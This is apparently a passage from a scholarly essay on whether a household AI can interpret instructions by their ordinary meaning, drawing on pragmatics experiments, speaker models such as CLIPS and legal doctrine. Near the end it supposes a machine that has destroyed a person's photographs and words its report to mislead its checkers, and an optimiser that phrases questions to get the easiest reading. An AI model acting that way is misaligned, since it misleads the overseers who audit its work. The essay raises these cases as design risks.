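- When everyone could see a card with pears and another with pears and bananas, all 33 children reliably chose the one with only pears.
- When there were two possible cards and the speaker couldn't see one of them, 14 children reliably chose the card the speaker could see.
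- When the card with only pears was the hidden one, the right answer was the card with pears and bananas. Only four children reliably chose it, and nine of the 36 adults also failed to do so.

These children could reason about beliefs, but most of them didn't do so when an instruction required it.

A difference in knowledge can also affect how people interpret a plain statement. Mazzarella and Noveck describe an experiment in which a puppet looked into two of three boxes and said that some of the boxes had strawberries. "Some" often suggests "not all", but the puppet didn't know what was in the third box. When asked about that box, autistic participants mostly said it had no strawberries, and were much less likely than other participants to say they didn't know. Other studies had found no difference between how autistic and non-autistic people understood "some" when the speaker's knowledge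 was not in question.

People can follow some everyday instructions without reasoning about the speaker's mind, but sarcastic ones require it. Suppose a friend helping a woman clear her shed has just thrown away paint she wanted to keep. She says, "Go on, throw the photographs out as well." He can understand her only if he realises that she values the photographs and expects him to know it. If she had asked him to carry them indoors, he could have done so without thinking about what she valued or what she expected him to know.

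Mazzarella and Noveck don't accept that these findings separate understanding from mindreading. They think people may have a specialised ability for working out what speakers mean, which can draw on beliefs about the speaker but doesn't always need them. In its simplest form, this ability is Sperber and Wilson's search for an interpretation that is relevant enough. Their disagreement with Kissine is therefore partly about whether to call this ability mindreading, since both sides accept that a listener can sometimes find the right interpretation without considering what the speaker believes.

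Brain imaging suggests that many people do think about the speaker when they interpret an indirect request. When non-autistic adults hear such requests, regions associated with theory of mind become active, as they do with irony. This doesn't show that people need to think about the speaker, because they may do so out of habit when a simpler method would have worked.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

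The older view that autistic people lack a theory of mind has also lost much of its support. *Theory of autistic mind*, a paper on how autistic and non-autistic people understand each other, cites a review of more than 50 studies which concluded that this claim "fails empirically". The paper also describes research that followed children for a year and a half. Most of the autistic children made steady progress, but they tended to grasp that people can hide their emotions before they grasped false beliefs, while typically developing children did the reverse. A test of false beliefs alone would therefore have missed some of what the autistic children understood.

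Non-autistic people often misjudge what autistic people are thinking and feeling, while autistic people frequently understand one another well. The sociologist Damian Milton called this the double empathy problem, and argued in 2012 that such misunderstandings come from differences in two people's experiences and expectations, not from a defect in one of them. If so, the irony scores may partly reflect how different the viewers were from the people in the videos. Deliens and colleagues did not compare autistic and non-autistic speakers, so their results can't show whether this is true.

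The request studies may also have involved more mindreading than they seem to. Kissine's *Pragmatics, Cognitive Flexibility and Autism Spectrum Disorders* reviewed evidence that autistic people are generally good at recognising what others want and at telling a deliberate result from a lucky one. To understand "He has no hat" as a request, a child may only need to see that the adult wants the toy to have a hat. This still involves recognising the adult's desire, though not reasoning about her beliefs.

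An even simpler kind of information might be enough. Butterfill and Apperly, in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that infants, some animals and busy adults may keep track of what others see, know and believe without representing these as mental states. In the Potato Head study, the adult said the same words about the hat in the first and third phases, but she was playing with the child in one and looking at a magazine in the other. A child who used the adult's gaze to tell a request from a comment would be using information about what she could see, without necessarily thinking about her mind.

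## How does a model of the speaker resolve an ambiguous instruction?

It is hard to observe how much one person thinks about another's mind. A computer model of a listener is easier to study because its designers decide what information it has and can remove some of it to see what stops working.

### "Bring me the blue one"

In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's idea of a cooperative speaker into the Rational Speech Act model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Suppose these are on a table and somebody tells a machine, "Bring me the blue one." The speaker wants one object and can describe it with only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

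The model has three formulas. Write o for an object and w for a word.

- Literal listener: L₀(o | w) ∝ P(o) × [1 if w is true of o, otherwise 0]
- Speaker: S₁(w | o) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(o | w) − C(w)))
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(o | w) ∝ P(o) × S₁(w | o)

∝ means "in proportion to": the machine works out the right-hand side for every option and scales the results to add up to 1. P(o) is the probability, before anyone speaks, that o is the object the speaker wants. C(w) is a penalty for using a word, such as for the effort of saying it, and α is how reliably the speaker picks the best word. If every object is equally likely, C(w) is 0 for every word, and α is 1, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to its chance of leading a literal listener to the right object.

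1. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle 0.5 each.
2. A speaker who wants the blue circle can say "circle", which always works on a literal listener, or "blue", which works half the time. She says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3.
3. A speaker who wants the blue square can say "blue" or "square". Each works half the time, so she says each with probability 1/2.
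4. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares 1/2 for the square with 1/3 for the circle. The square gets (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), which is 0.6, and the circle gets 0.4.

The machine should therefore bring the square, because a speaker who wanted the circle would probably have said "circle". The preference is weak because this speaker is rather careless. If α is 4, a speaker who wants the circle says "blue" only about 6 per cent of the time, and the probability that the speaker wants the square rises to about 0.89.

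This calculation uses a generic model of the speaker. It assumes that speakers choose true words and prefer helpful ones, and it gives 0.6 whoever is speaking. The machine could include facts about an individual through P(o). For example, if it has a record that this person usually asks for circles, it might start with 0.6 for the blue circle, 0.3 for the blue square and 0.1 for the green square. The blue circle then gets 0.57 and the blue square 0.43, provided the speaker still chooses her words for a listener without that record. But the same starting probabilities could come from a fact about the world, such as a round hole in the puzzle the speaker is doing.

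Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, applied the same reasoning to longer instructions. In one example, the instruction was to walk along a blue carpet and pass two objects. Several routes fit, and a system that used only the instruction walked too far. Adding a model of the speaker made it stop earlier, because the longer route ended at a sofa and "go to the sofa" would have been an easier way to describe it. The system estimated how likely each candidate route was to produce the instruction's words, using a neural network trained on examples of how people describe routes. This improved accuracy in most of the settings tested, by up to 10 per cent. The network had no information about who was speaking, so this speaker model is generic too.

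### Whether people reason this way

Frank and Goodman reported a correlation of 0.99 between the model's predictions and people's choices. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) argue that this is weaker evidence than it looks. In most of the original displays, the word fitted only one object, or fitted several that reasoning about the speaker could not distinguish. Such reasoning could pick out a single object in only about 17 per cent of the displays.

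Sikos and colleagues ran three online experiments with new displays. Overall, the Rational Speech Act model did no better than a literal listener that also had information about which objects people expect a speaker to mention. In the last experiment, they tried to make people think harder by asking them to help defuse a supervillain's bomb. One kind of display had a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. When the word was a colour, such as "blue", 61 per cent of participants chose the object that reasoning about the speaker favours, here the blue boot. When it was a shape, such as "boot", only 37 per cent did. The rest chose the equivalent of the green boot, although a speaker who wanted that could have said "green". Each participant answered only one question, so people might do better with practice.

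The results also suggest that people playing the speaker do choose informative words. If so, a machine that reasons about the speaker could find the right boot more often than a typical person would. It would also depart from the ordinary reading, because most people who hear "boot" in that display choose the green one.

People seem to take account of the kind of speaker they are interpreting. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025), participants divided 100 points between objects that a message might refer to. For example, the message might be "red" when there was a red square and a red triangle, and the sender could have sent "triangle" but had no message for "square". This favours the square, because a sender who meant the triangle could have sent "triangle". Participants gave the square 71 points on average when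 they thought the sender was an adult, and 57 when they thought it was a four-year-old. The child had supposedly been writing to an alien, which might have affected the answers, but a second experiment without the alien found a smaller effect in the same direction.

A child who picks a true message at random still gives the listener some information. "Red" is the only true message she can send for the square, but she would send it only half the time for the triangle, so the listener should give the square 67 of the 100 points. Participants gave it 57 on average, which suggests that many ignored what else the child could have sent. In their written explanations, 23 of the 39 people in that condition described their answer as a guess, compared with 16 of the 40 who thought the sender was an adult.

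### Forks and knives for three

The Rational Speech Act model starts with a list of objects, but somebody giving an order at home usually has a larger goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that infers that goal from both what the person says and what she has been doing.

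1. Goal prior. CLIPS starts with a list of goals the person might have and treats them all as equally likely.
2. Joint plan. For each goal, it works out how a fairly efficient person would divide the work between herself and the machine. The person can make mistakes, but costly ones are less likely.
3. Utterance model. It assumes that the person mentions only a few important steps from the next part of the plan. A language model estimates how likely she would be to describe those steps in the words she actually used.
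4. Bayesian update. It multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability of the person's actions and words if she had that goal, then scales the results to add up to 1.
5. Choice of action. For each action it could take, it averages the cost of reaching the possible goals, giving more weight to likelier goals, and takes the action with the lowest average.

The machine infers the person's goal using P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal). It has to leave its own actions out of this update. Otherwise, if it had been standing still, it would treat that as evidence that the person's goal needed no help.

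In one of the examples, a person puts three plates on a dinner table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she could be laying the table for two, three or four, and that each is equally likely at first. Somebody laying for two would almost never put out three plates before asking, so the probability of seeing three plates in that case is 0.02. It is 0.60 if she is laying for three, and 0.18 if she is laying for four, since she might fetch the last plate later. Her words fit all three goals equally well, so they don't favour any of them. Scaled to sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.025 for two places, 0.75 for three and 0.225 for four.

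Suppose each unnecessary set of cutlery carries a penalty of 1, because somebody has to put it back, and a second trip to the drawer carries a penalty of 2. Bringing three sets has an expected penalty of 0.025 × 1 + 0.225 × 2, or 0.475. The expected penalty is 0.80 for four sets and 1.95 for two, so the machine brings three. If the penalty for a second trip were 4 instead, four sets would be the better choice, at 0.80 against 0.925, even though the person is still most likely to be laying for three. CLIPS makes a similar choice in a game where a person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two red doors. It unlocks the one that leads to two of the gems she might be after.

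Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems from this game, in which a person and an assistant use keys and doors to reach one of four gems, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. They also tested versions with less information. The table shows the share of each system's choices that were correct and the length of its plans relative to those of CLIPS.

| What the system used | Correct choices, gems | Correct choices, household | Plan length, gems | Plan length, household |
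|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 97% | 87% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only, with the speaker model | 90% | 59% | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 43% | 61% | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Words only, read literally | 58–65% | 64% | 1.54–1.55 | 1.48 |

In the gem game, the speaker model produced most of the improvement over literal reading without any information about what the person had been doing. In the household, the speaker model alone found 96 per cent of the right actions, compared with 70 per cent for literal reading, but it also took many unnecessary ones, so the share of its choices that were correct did not rise. The system needed to take the person's actions into account to fix this, much as an assistant can tell from the plates how many forks to bring.

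These results probably overstate how well CLIPS works. The tests used a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes, and the longest list of goals had only 12 entries. CLIPS checks every goal on its list, which would be impractical in a real house, where people want an enormous range of things. It also couldn't ask questions, such as how many people were coming to dinner.

### Four levels of ambiguity

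*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) describes a larger test. A simulated person works on a household task in a scene that typically has more than 200 movable objects, then stops and asks a robot for help. Everything is in text, so the robot doesn't have to recognise objects by sight. The instructions have four levels of ambiguity.

- Level 1: the words are enough to identify what the person wants.
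- Level 2: the words fit several objects, but only the right ones would help with the person's goal, which the robot has to infer from her earlier actions.
- Level 3: the robot also has to consider why the person chose those words. For example, books are lying all over the room and the only coat is on the sofa. The person needs both books and the coat, and says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" She probably means the book on the sofa, because she could have asked for the coat without saying where it was.
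- Level 4: something is still unclear after all this reasoning. A picnic needs one more fruit, and the robot can't tell whether the person would prefer an apple or a banana.

A version of the Rational Speech Act model generated the wording of the instructions, on the assumption that the listener already knew the person's goal. A real robot has to infer that goal, so it cannot resolve some of the level 3 instructions with certainty.

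Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, tried a method called FISER on the second version of the benchmark. A system using FISER first works out what the person wants the robot to do, then plans how to do it. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (October 2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, reported results for newer language models with FISER prompts. The table shows success rates from the three papers. The copying rule is a simple program that fetches the same kind of thing the person has been handling.

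| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Copying rule | 100% | 64% | 39% | 29% |
| Small model trained on the benchmark, with FISER | 89% | 74% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with FISER prompts | 80% | 36% | 18% | 17% |
| GPT-5, with FISER prompts | 81% | 18% | 8% | 7% |

GPT-5 appears to be the newest model with published results on this benchmark, but OpenAI has since released several more capable models, so GPT-5's scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now. They may also understate what GPT-5 could do, since the older GPT-4 Turbo scored higher at levels 2 to 4, though on different episodes and with different worked examples in its prompts. On another task, *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models resolved underspecified instructions as a cooperative speaker would intend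 in 98, 92 and 89 per cent of cases respectively.

Some of the failures also reflect what the benchmark counts as a goal. GPT-4 Turbo picked up a radish for someone making soup because some soups contain radish. This was wrong only because the simulated people never want radishes for soup. The small model was trained on many episodes from the same program that generated the test, so it could have learned the program's patterns, which may be how it beat people at levels 3 and 4.

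Without the step for working out what the person wanted, the small model's success rate fell from 74 to 55 per cent at level 2 and from 52 to 36 per cent at level 3. It also fell from 89 to 78 per cent at level 1, where the words already identify the object, so part of the step's benefit must come simply from dividing the problem in two. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues also tried giving the models a generated description and picture of each step the person had taken, but this made no significant difference for any of the four models at any level. The text already included every relevant fact about the objects, so describing the scene further could not supply what was missing.

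### What the information is about

These systems use information about the world, about people in general and about one person.

| | The world | People in general | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the blue one" | The objects and which words are true of them | Speakers prefer words that are true, informative and easy to say | Nothing, unless it affects P(o) |
| CLIPS | Where things are, what each action does and what it costs | The goals people have, how efficiently they act and how they put plans into words | What this person has just done, and the goal it suggests |
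| HandMeThat | The objects, their properties and their places | Common household tasks and how people word requests | What this person has just done, and any preference for apples |

The four-year-old in Mayn and colleagues' experiment falls between the last two columns. Her age is a fact about her, but participants used it only to decide what kind of speaker she was.

CLIPS has a very crude explicit model of the person, little more than a goal and a number for how efficiently she acts. This model seems far less detailed than anything Yudkowsky wanted to rule out. But CLIPS also uses a language model to estimate the probability of her words. Because the language model was trained on human writing, it may contain much more information about people than the rest of the system.

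If designers remove only the information about one person, the machine still brings the blue square and can follow directions along the blue carpet. CLIPS becomes something like the version that used only words, which made good choices in the gem game but did many unnecessary things in the household. In the picnic example, the machine has to guess between the apple and the banana, or ask.

The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because some evidence about a person is also evidence about the world. The three plates are on the table whoever put them there, and a rule that each plate needs one knife and one fork gives the right number without referring to what anyone wants. The copying rule in HandMeThat uses what the person has been handling but doesn't represent her goal, so it is behaviourist in the original sense. It came close to the human scores at levels 3 and 4.

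But the copying rule had advantages that a household machine would lack. It had exact information about every object and the logical form of each instruction. The researchers had also arranged the episodes so that the person's earlier actions would predict what she wanted next. After three plates, the rule would fetch a fourth if the instruction allowed it, unless somebody had also added the fact that plates go with forks.

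If we also remove the information about people in general, we are left with the literal listener. In the CLIPS tests, literal systems made the right choice about 60 per cent of the time, and their plans were about 50 per cent longer. Those systems also had no rule about plates and forks, so a machine with good general knowledge of objects would probably do better. That knowledge doesn't help with the blue square and the blue circle if neither is more useful than the other. The only evidence is that the speaker said "blue" when she could have said "circle", and a machine can't use it without some model of how speakers choose their words.

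## Can a machine read an instruction as an ordinary reader would?

A machine can avoid modelling a particular speaker by following the ordinary reading of her words, even if she meant something else. Schneier and Raghavan's Genie coefficient would judge machines by a similar standard, and courts have long interpreted documents this way.

### The normal speaker of English

In *The Theory of Legal Interpretation* (1899), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a court should ask what a document's words would mean "in the mouth of a normal speaker of English" who used them in the same circumstances. Holmes compared this imaginary speaker to the "prudent man", whose behaviour courts use as a standard for judging real people. A court can hear evidence about the circumstances, but only to work out what the normal speaker would have meant in them.

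Holmes applied the test strictly. If two people agreed aloud that "five hundred feet" in their contract would mean one hundred inches, he didn't think a court should read the contract that way. If someone gave away "my gold watch" and owned several, he supposed that a court would refuse to hear which one the giver meant. He made an exception for names. If a gift goes to John Smith and there are two John Smiths, the court can ask which one the giver meant, because a name is supposed to belong to only one person. A household machine would need the same exception. If someone who knows two Johns tells it to "ring John", imagining what a normal speaker would mean may not help, and the machine has to ask her or use something it knows about her.

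His main reason for the test came from contracts, where the two sides may have meant different things. If courts looked for private meanings, they would often find that the sides had never agreed, and the losing side could escape the contract. Each side also knows that the other will take its words in their normal sense, so it can't complain if a court does the same. Lawyers call this the objective theory of contract.

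An order at home usually expresses one person's wishes, so there is no second party for the rule to protect. Holmes granted that people ruled by a despot who cut off heads for mistakes would use every available means to find out what the despot wanted. He still thought courts should treat statutes like contracts and ask what the statute means, not what the legislature meant. An order about a shed seems closer to the despot's command than to a statute or contract. But part of Holmes's argument still applies, because a woman who knows how the machine will interpret her words can choose them accordingly, and her family can predict what it will do.

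Textualists, who think judges should apply a statute's words as the public would understand them, rely on the same idea. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, quotes Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who wrote that the only question is how an ordinary user of English would read the words. *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation* reports that about 223,000 American cases contain the phrase "ordinary meaning". One federal court quoted by Tobia is less strict than Holmes. It gives words their ordinary meaning unless both parties intended and agreed to a different one, so it might accept the hundred inches.

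Philosophers of art disagree about a similar question. Actual intentionalists, such as Noël Carroll, think that a poem or novel means what its author intended, as long as the words can bear that meaning. Hypothetical intentionalists, such as William Tolhurst and Jerrold Levinson, think it means what a suitably informed reader would most reasonably suppose the author intended, even if the author's diary later proves the reader wrong. Carroll compares reading to conversation, in which people want to know what the other person means. Levinson agreed about conversation but thought literature was different, so he would probably not have applied his theory to an order about a shed.

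### How far readers agree

The proposal works only if an ordinary reading exists. Tobia tested this with the word "vehicle", which lawyers often discuss using an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. He randomly assigned each of 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 people recruited online to one of three tasks about 25 things, including cars, canoes and crutches.

- Some simply said whether each thing was a vehicle.
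- Some decided from a dictionary definition.
- Some decided from data about how people use the word, such as the words that often appear near it and a few sample sentences.

In the last two tasks, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with the invented word "ailac", so that people couldn't rely on already knowing what it meant.

The judges, students and online participants gave very similar answers to the first task. They mostly agreed about trucks and crutches, but each group split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle. About 5 per cent of the online group denied that a car is one. Tobia takes no position on how many people must agree before a reading counts as ordinary, and he calculated his results with cutoffs of 50, 75 and 90 per cent. A canoe might pass the 50 per cent cutoff but would fail the other two.

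The other tasks often led people to a different answer. Every judge who relied on ordinary understanding said that a bus is a vehicle, but 32 per cent of those who used the data on word use said it wasn't. With a 50 per cent cutoff, 81 per cent of the judges who used that data were wrong about aeroplanes. Relying on either the dictionary or the data typically produced an error rate of 20 to 35 per cent. In a further test with 2,835 people and ten words, including "weapon" and "food", the error rate for word-use data was about 42 per cent at the same cutoff.

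These errors happened partly because people usually write "vehicle" when they mean a car. Two supporters of using such data reported on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that they had found no example of "vehicle" used for an aeroplane. They asked whether a use can be ordinary if it is possible but unrecorded. Tobia thinks it can, since most people say that an aeroplane is a vehicle when asked. In *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023) suggest that judges could sometimes combine dictionaries, data on word use and surveys.

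A machine with a record of how people use words might therefore misjudge how people understand those words. But Tobia's participants worked from only a short list of words and a few sentences, while a language model learns from billions of words.

### Language models as ordinary readers

In *Snell v. United Specialty* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, suggested that language models might help judges find ordinary meanings. James Snell had insurance for "landscaping", and a child was hurt on a trampoline he had installed in the ground. Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful. A definition that required landscaping to be natural would exclude paths and lights, and one that required an aesthetic purpose would exclude regrading a garden to keep water out of a basement. He got a sensible general definition from ChatGPT, and then the answer that installing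 the trampoline could count as landscaping.

His best reason for consulting a model was that it learns from ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads. He thought surveys were "wildly impractical" for judges, who lack the time and money to run them. He also worried that models can produce false information, that their training data includes little from people who rarely write online, and that lawyers might reword a question until they got the answer they wanted. He thought he should have asked only for the general meaning of "landscaping", not whether it covered the trampoline. A household machine can't limit itself to general meanings, because it has to decide whether these particular shelves are part of the shed.

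In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes. Other researchers had already collected about 30 human verdicts on each dispute. Each model judged every dispute under nine phrasings of the question, such as whether John is covered, whether he is not covered, and whether the model disagrees that he is covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model's verdict changed with the phrasing. Three of the models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked a plain yes-or-no question.

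GPT-4 was more consistent than these totals suggest. It reached the same verdict in at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the disputes, and one of the phrasings (whether you disagree that John is not covered) is hard for people too. With the plain question, its output predicted the majority view among people 83 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "covered" would have scored 61 per cent. But the researchers used the human verdicts to choose the cutoff for counting GPT-4's output as a yes, so 83 per cent is a high estimate. In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17 per cent of people did.

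Purushothama and colleagues also describe a test by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who used 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions and found that the answers varied considerably. But *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that, on other tasks, much of this sensitivity to wording came from crude scoring, such as comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. Purushothama and colleagues also scored by probability, using the first word of the answer, though they checked this against answers they had read themselves. Most of their models were small and all are now old, so current models would probably do better.

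Designers could choose one phrasing of the question, test it against a survey and never change it. Otherwise, a capable optimiser might word its own questions to produce whichever reading was easiest to carry out.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, got much better results with newer models. When they had earlier argued for using language models to interpret contracts, critics objected that nobody could check the answers. So they took real contracts, hid a clause in each, and asked people and language models to choose from four answers about what it required. In one dispute, an artist's injury forces a show to close, and the question is whether the agency that booked the show still gets its commission. The hidden clause says it does, unless the agency was grossly negligent. Across three such disputes, 465 members of the public were right 55 per cent of the time, 48 lawyers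 and judges 59 per cent, and six language models 88 per cent.

These scores measure how well a reader recovers what the parties wrote, not how closely that reader resembles an ordinary person. Only 32 per cent of the public got the commission question right, while the leading models scored over 90 per cent. A model that read as the public does would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time. If the machine's job is to give people what they meant, it is good that the models did better, but the ordinary reader is then no longer the standard.

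Given only the contract's title, the models were still right 68 per cent of the time. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and a third from the particular wording. The models had something like a generic speaker model of people who write contracts. It was least reliable when the parties had chosen something unusual, in which case the models were right about 60 per cent of the time.

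Even good models may not read the way the public does. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) report that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret generics, which are general statements without "all" or "some", such as "Dogs bark". The models they tested included ChatGPT-5.

### When the majority reading is the riskier one

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises asking a model for "the" ordinary meaning, because this assumes there is one correct answer. A single answer would hide the even split over the canoe. A machine could instead estimate the proportion of readers who favour each meaning, but it would still have to decide what to do.

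Suppose a woman tells a machine, "Clear out the shed." Out of 100 ordinary readers, 70 take this to mean "throw the contents away" (reading A), and 30 take it to mean "carry the contents out and keep them" (reading B). If she meant B and the machine acts on A, it destroys her photographs, a loss of 100. If she meant A and it acts on B, she has junk on the lawn that somebody must take to the tip, a loss of 10. For now, we treat the readers' votes as probabilities.

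| What the machine does | Cost if she meant A (70%) | Cost if she meant B (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the contents away (A) | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Carries them out and keeps them (B) | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The machine should therefore carry the things out, although most readers would have thrown them away. If p is the probability that she meant A, A is the better choice only when 100 × (1 − p) is less than 10 × p, so p must be above about 0.91. Even Tobia's strictest cutoff is slightly too low for this order. If 90 readers out of 100 favour A, throwing the things away has an expected loss of 10, and keeping them has an expected loss of 9. In the original case, the machine should ask her if a question would settle the matter and the loss from interrupting her is less than 7.

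However, the share of readers who vote for an interpretation is not the probability that the speaker meant it. If every reader thought A was only slightly more likely than B, all 100 would vote for A, yet the chance that she meant A would be little better than even. The designers could ask readers how sure they are, or check past verdicts against what speakers later said they had meant. The second method uses information about real speakers, though only in aggregate.

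How bad a mistake would be is harder to estimate without modelling anyone's interests. The machine could prefer actions it can undo, since whether an action can be undone is a fact about the world. It would then keep the photographs for now, because it can take them to the tip tomorrow but can't get them back afterwards. But sweeping the dust out of the shed is also hard to undo, and a machine that treated all permanent changes alike would keep the dust too. Market prices don't distinguish the photographs from the dust either, because hardly anyone would pay much for a stranger's family photographs.

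The machine could also ask the ordinary readers how bad each mistake would be. They would probably rate a mistake with photographs as worse than a mistake with dust. But the machine would then have a model of what people in general value, not only of how they choose words. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a sign error applies here, since a misplaced minus sign would make the machine use the same ratings to choose what to destroy first.

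Or the designers could decide in advance which mistakes are worse, with a rule such as "never destroy belongings unless the order clearly requires it". Courts use similar rules. They tend to resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and one in an insurance policy against the company that wrote it. A judge can apply these rules without estimating how much a mistake would harm the people in the case. Whoever writes the rules has to think about people's interests, but the machine applying them doesn't. I think this is the best option for a behaviourist genie, although no list of rules will cover every case.

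### Which readers, and how much they know

In parts of the American South, a toboggan is a woollen hat. When Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word, it described only the sled. A machine given the instruction "Put the baby's toboggan on" in Tennessee needs a way to determine which readers' usage to follow.

Holmes thought a court could presume that a writer followed the usage of his place or class, if a normal person in his situation would do so. But it is hard to say how small the class can be. A region or a trade seems acceptable. A family of four who all call the garage "the shed" also has a shared usage, and a visitor who stayed for a week would learn it. If the family shrinks to one person, the custom of the class is just that person's usage, and following it means modelling an individual speaker. Designers would have to choose a minimum size, and wherever they set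 it, the machine will misread somebody whose group is too small.

The amount of context also changes the ordinary reading. Tobia points out that a ban on "any and all vehicles" might reasonably cover bicycles, but one on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" might not. Facts outside the sentence can matter even more. In the trampoline case, the court could rule out coverage without deciding what "landscaping" means, because Alabama law makes an insurance application part of the policy, and Snell had stated in his application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment.

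If the machine tells its imaginary reader only about the shed and the date, the reader will empty the shed. If it adds that painters are coming to the garage on Friday, many readers would start to doubt that she meant the shed. If it adds that she has said "shed" for "garage" for years, almost any competent reader would go to the garage. The test is still what an ordinary reader would think, but to apply it the machine now needs a record of what the speaker has said in the past. To exclude such records, the designers would have to decide in advance which facts the reader can have, as rules of evidence do for a court. They might allow the room, its contents and the calendar, but not what this person has said before.

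### Whether the speaker comes back in

Ordinary readers may interpret an instruction by thinking about what the speaker intends. Holmes's test is what words would mean when a normal speaker uses them, and in hypothetical intentionalism, the reader attributes an intention to the author. A machine that copies these readers' interpretations may therefore end up with a model of speakers.

How much a machine needs to model intent depends on how it copies ordinary readers' interpretations. It could look them up in a stored list. The list would contain the results of other people's inferences about intent but no way to make new ones, so it would be useless for an instruction that those readers had never been shown.

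Alternatively, the machine could ask real people what the words mean in their setting. Purushothama and colleagues quote Chief Justice John Roberts, who suggested in court that the most useful method might be to "take a poll of 100 ordinary" speakers of English. The people would do all the thinking about the speaker, and the machine would only count their votes. This would be too slow for a burrito order, but it could be reasonable for an order to demolish a building.

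A program that predicts verdicts on new orders is more practical, and is the kind most likely to contain a speaker model. It wouldn't need one for every order, since people can follow many plain instructions without considering what the speaker believes. But to predict, for example, that readers will bring the blue square and not the blue circle, it would have to represent in some form that speakers who want the circle tend to say "circle".

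A predictor of ordinary readings won't satisfy anyone who wants a machine with no model of speakers at all. But Yudkowsky's proposal allows models of minds from an approved class, and this predictor seems a good candidate for approval. It could be the same for every user and learn nothing from any of them. It is also easier to check than a model of one person, because its designers can compare its predictions with survey results, whereas only the speaker can confirm what she meant. Predicting that 70 readers in 100 would choose reading A doesn't seem to require a model detailed enough to raise the worry about mindcrime.

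The audit argument is a more serious problem, because the people who check the machine's work are ordinary readers too. If the machine has thrown the photographs away and can predict how people take words, it could report "I have dealt with the photographs", and most readers would assume the photographs were safe. The designers could let the machine use the predictor only on incoming orders, not on its own reports, but this protects the audit only if nothing else in the machine has learned to make the same predictions. If the predictor is a general language model, the designers would also be approving everything else the model has learned about people.

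## What is lost when the particular speaker is ignored?

A machine that follows the ordinary reading of an instruction will sometimes fail to do what the speaker wanted. This can happen in at least four ways.

- Private vocabulary. The woman says "the shed" and means her garage.
- Slips. She says "Tuesday" and means "Thursday".
- False beliefs about the situation. She tells the machine to throw out the blue box because she thinks it holds old magazines, but somebody has put the family photographs in it.
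- Habitual omissions. She says "paint the door" and never mentions a colour, because she always wants the colour it was before.

The machine loses less if it can catch these without knowing anything about her, and sometimes it can.

### Slips and private words

*A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, by the philosopher Donald Davidson, takes its title from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play, who says the phrase when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Listeners usually understand mistakes like this at once. They realise something is wrong because the standard meaning would be absurd, and they find that a similar-sounding phrase makes sense.

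Neither clue is about the person speaking. If somebody says "Lead the way and we'll precede", a machine could correct the last word using a dictionary and a list of words that sound alike. "Tuesday" is harder because it isn't absurd, but the machine might find that the painters are coming on Thursday. The garage is harder still, because the order makes sense and nothing prompts the machine to look for another meaning.

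Davidson argued from malapropisms that a listener starts with a "prior theory" of how to interpret the speaker, based on things like the speaker's role, dress and past remarks. The listener then adjusts it into a "passing theory" for interpreting what the speaker is saying now. In his view, two people understand each other if their passing theories match, even if only for one sentence. Since nobody can learn a passing theory in advance, Davidson concluded that there is "no portable interpreting machine" for working out whatever anyone might say.

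Green (2001) replies in *Davidson's derangement* that explaining malapropisms requires only the familiar distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. That would preserve the idea of a shared language, but it wouldn't help the woman with the garage, because the machine would still have to find out what she meant.

Davidson's account is more favourable to a machine that knows nothing about the speaker than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that when people order a crate of lemons or direct a taxi driver, they may know so little about the listener that they can only speak in the standard way. People could speak to the machine in the same way.

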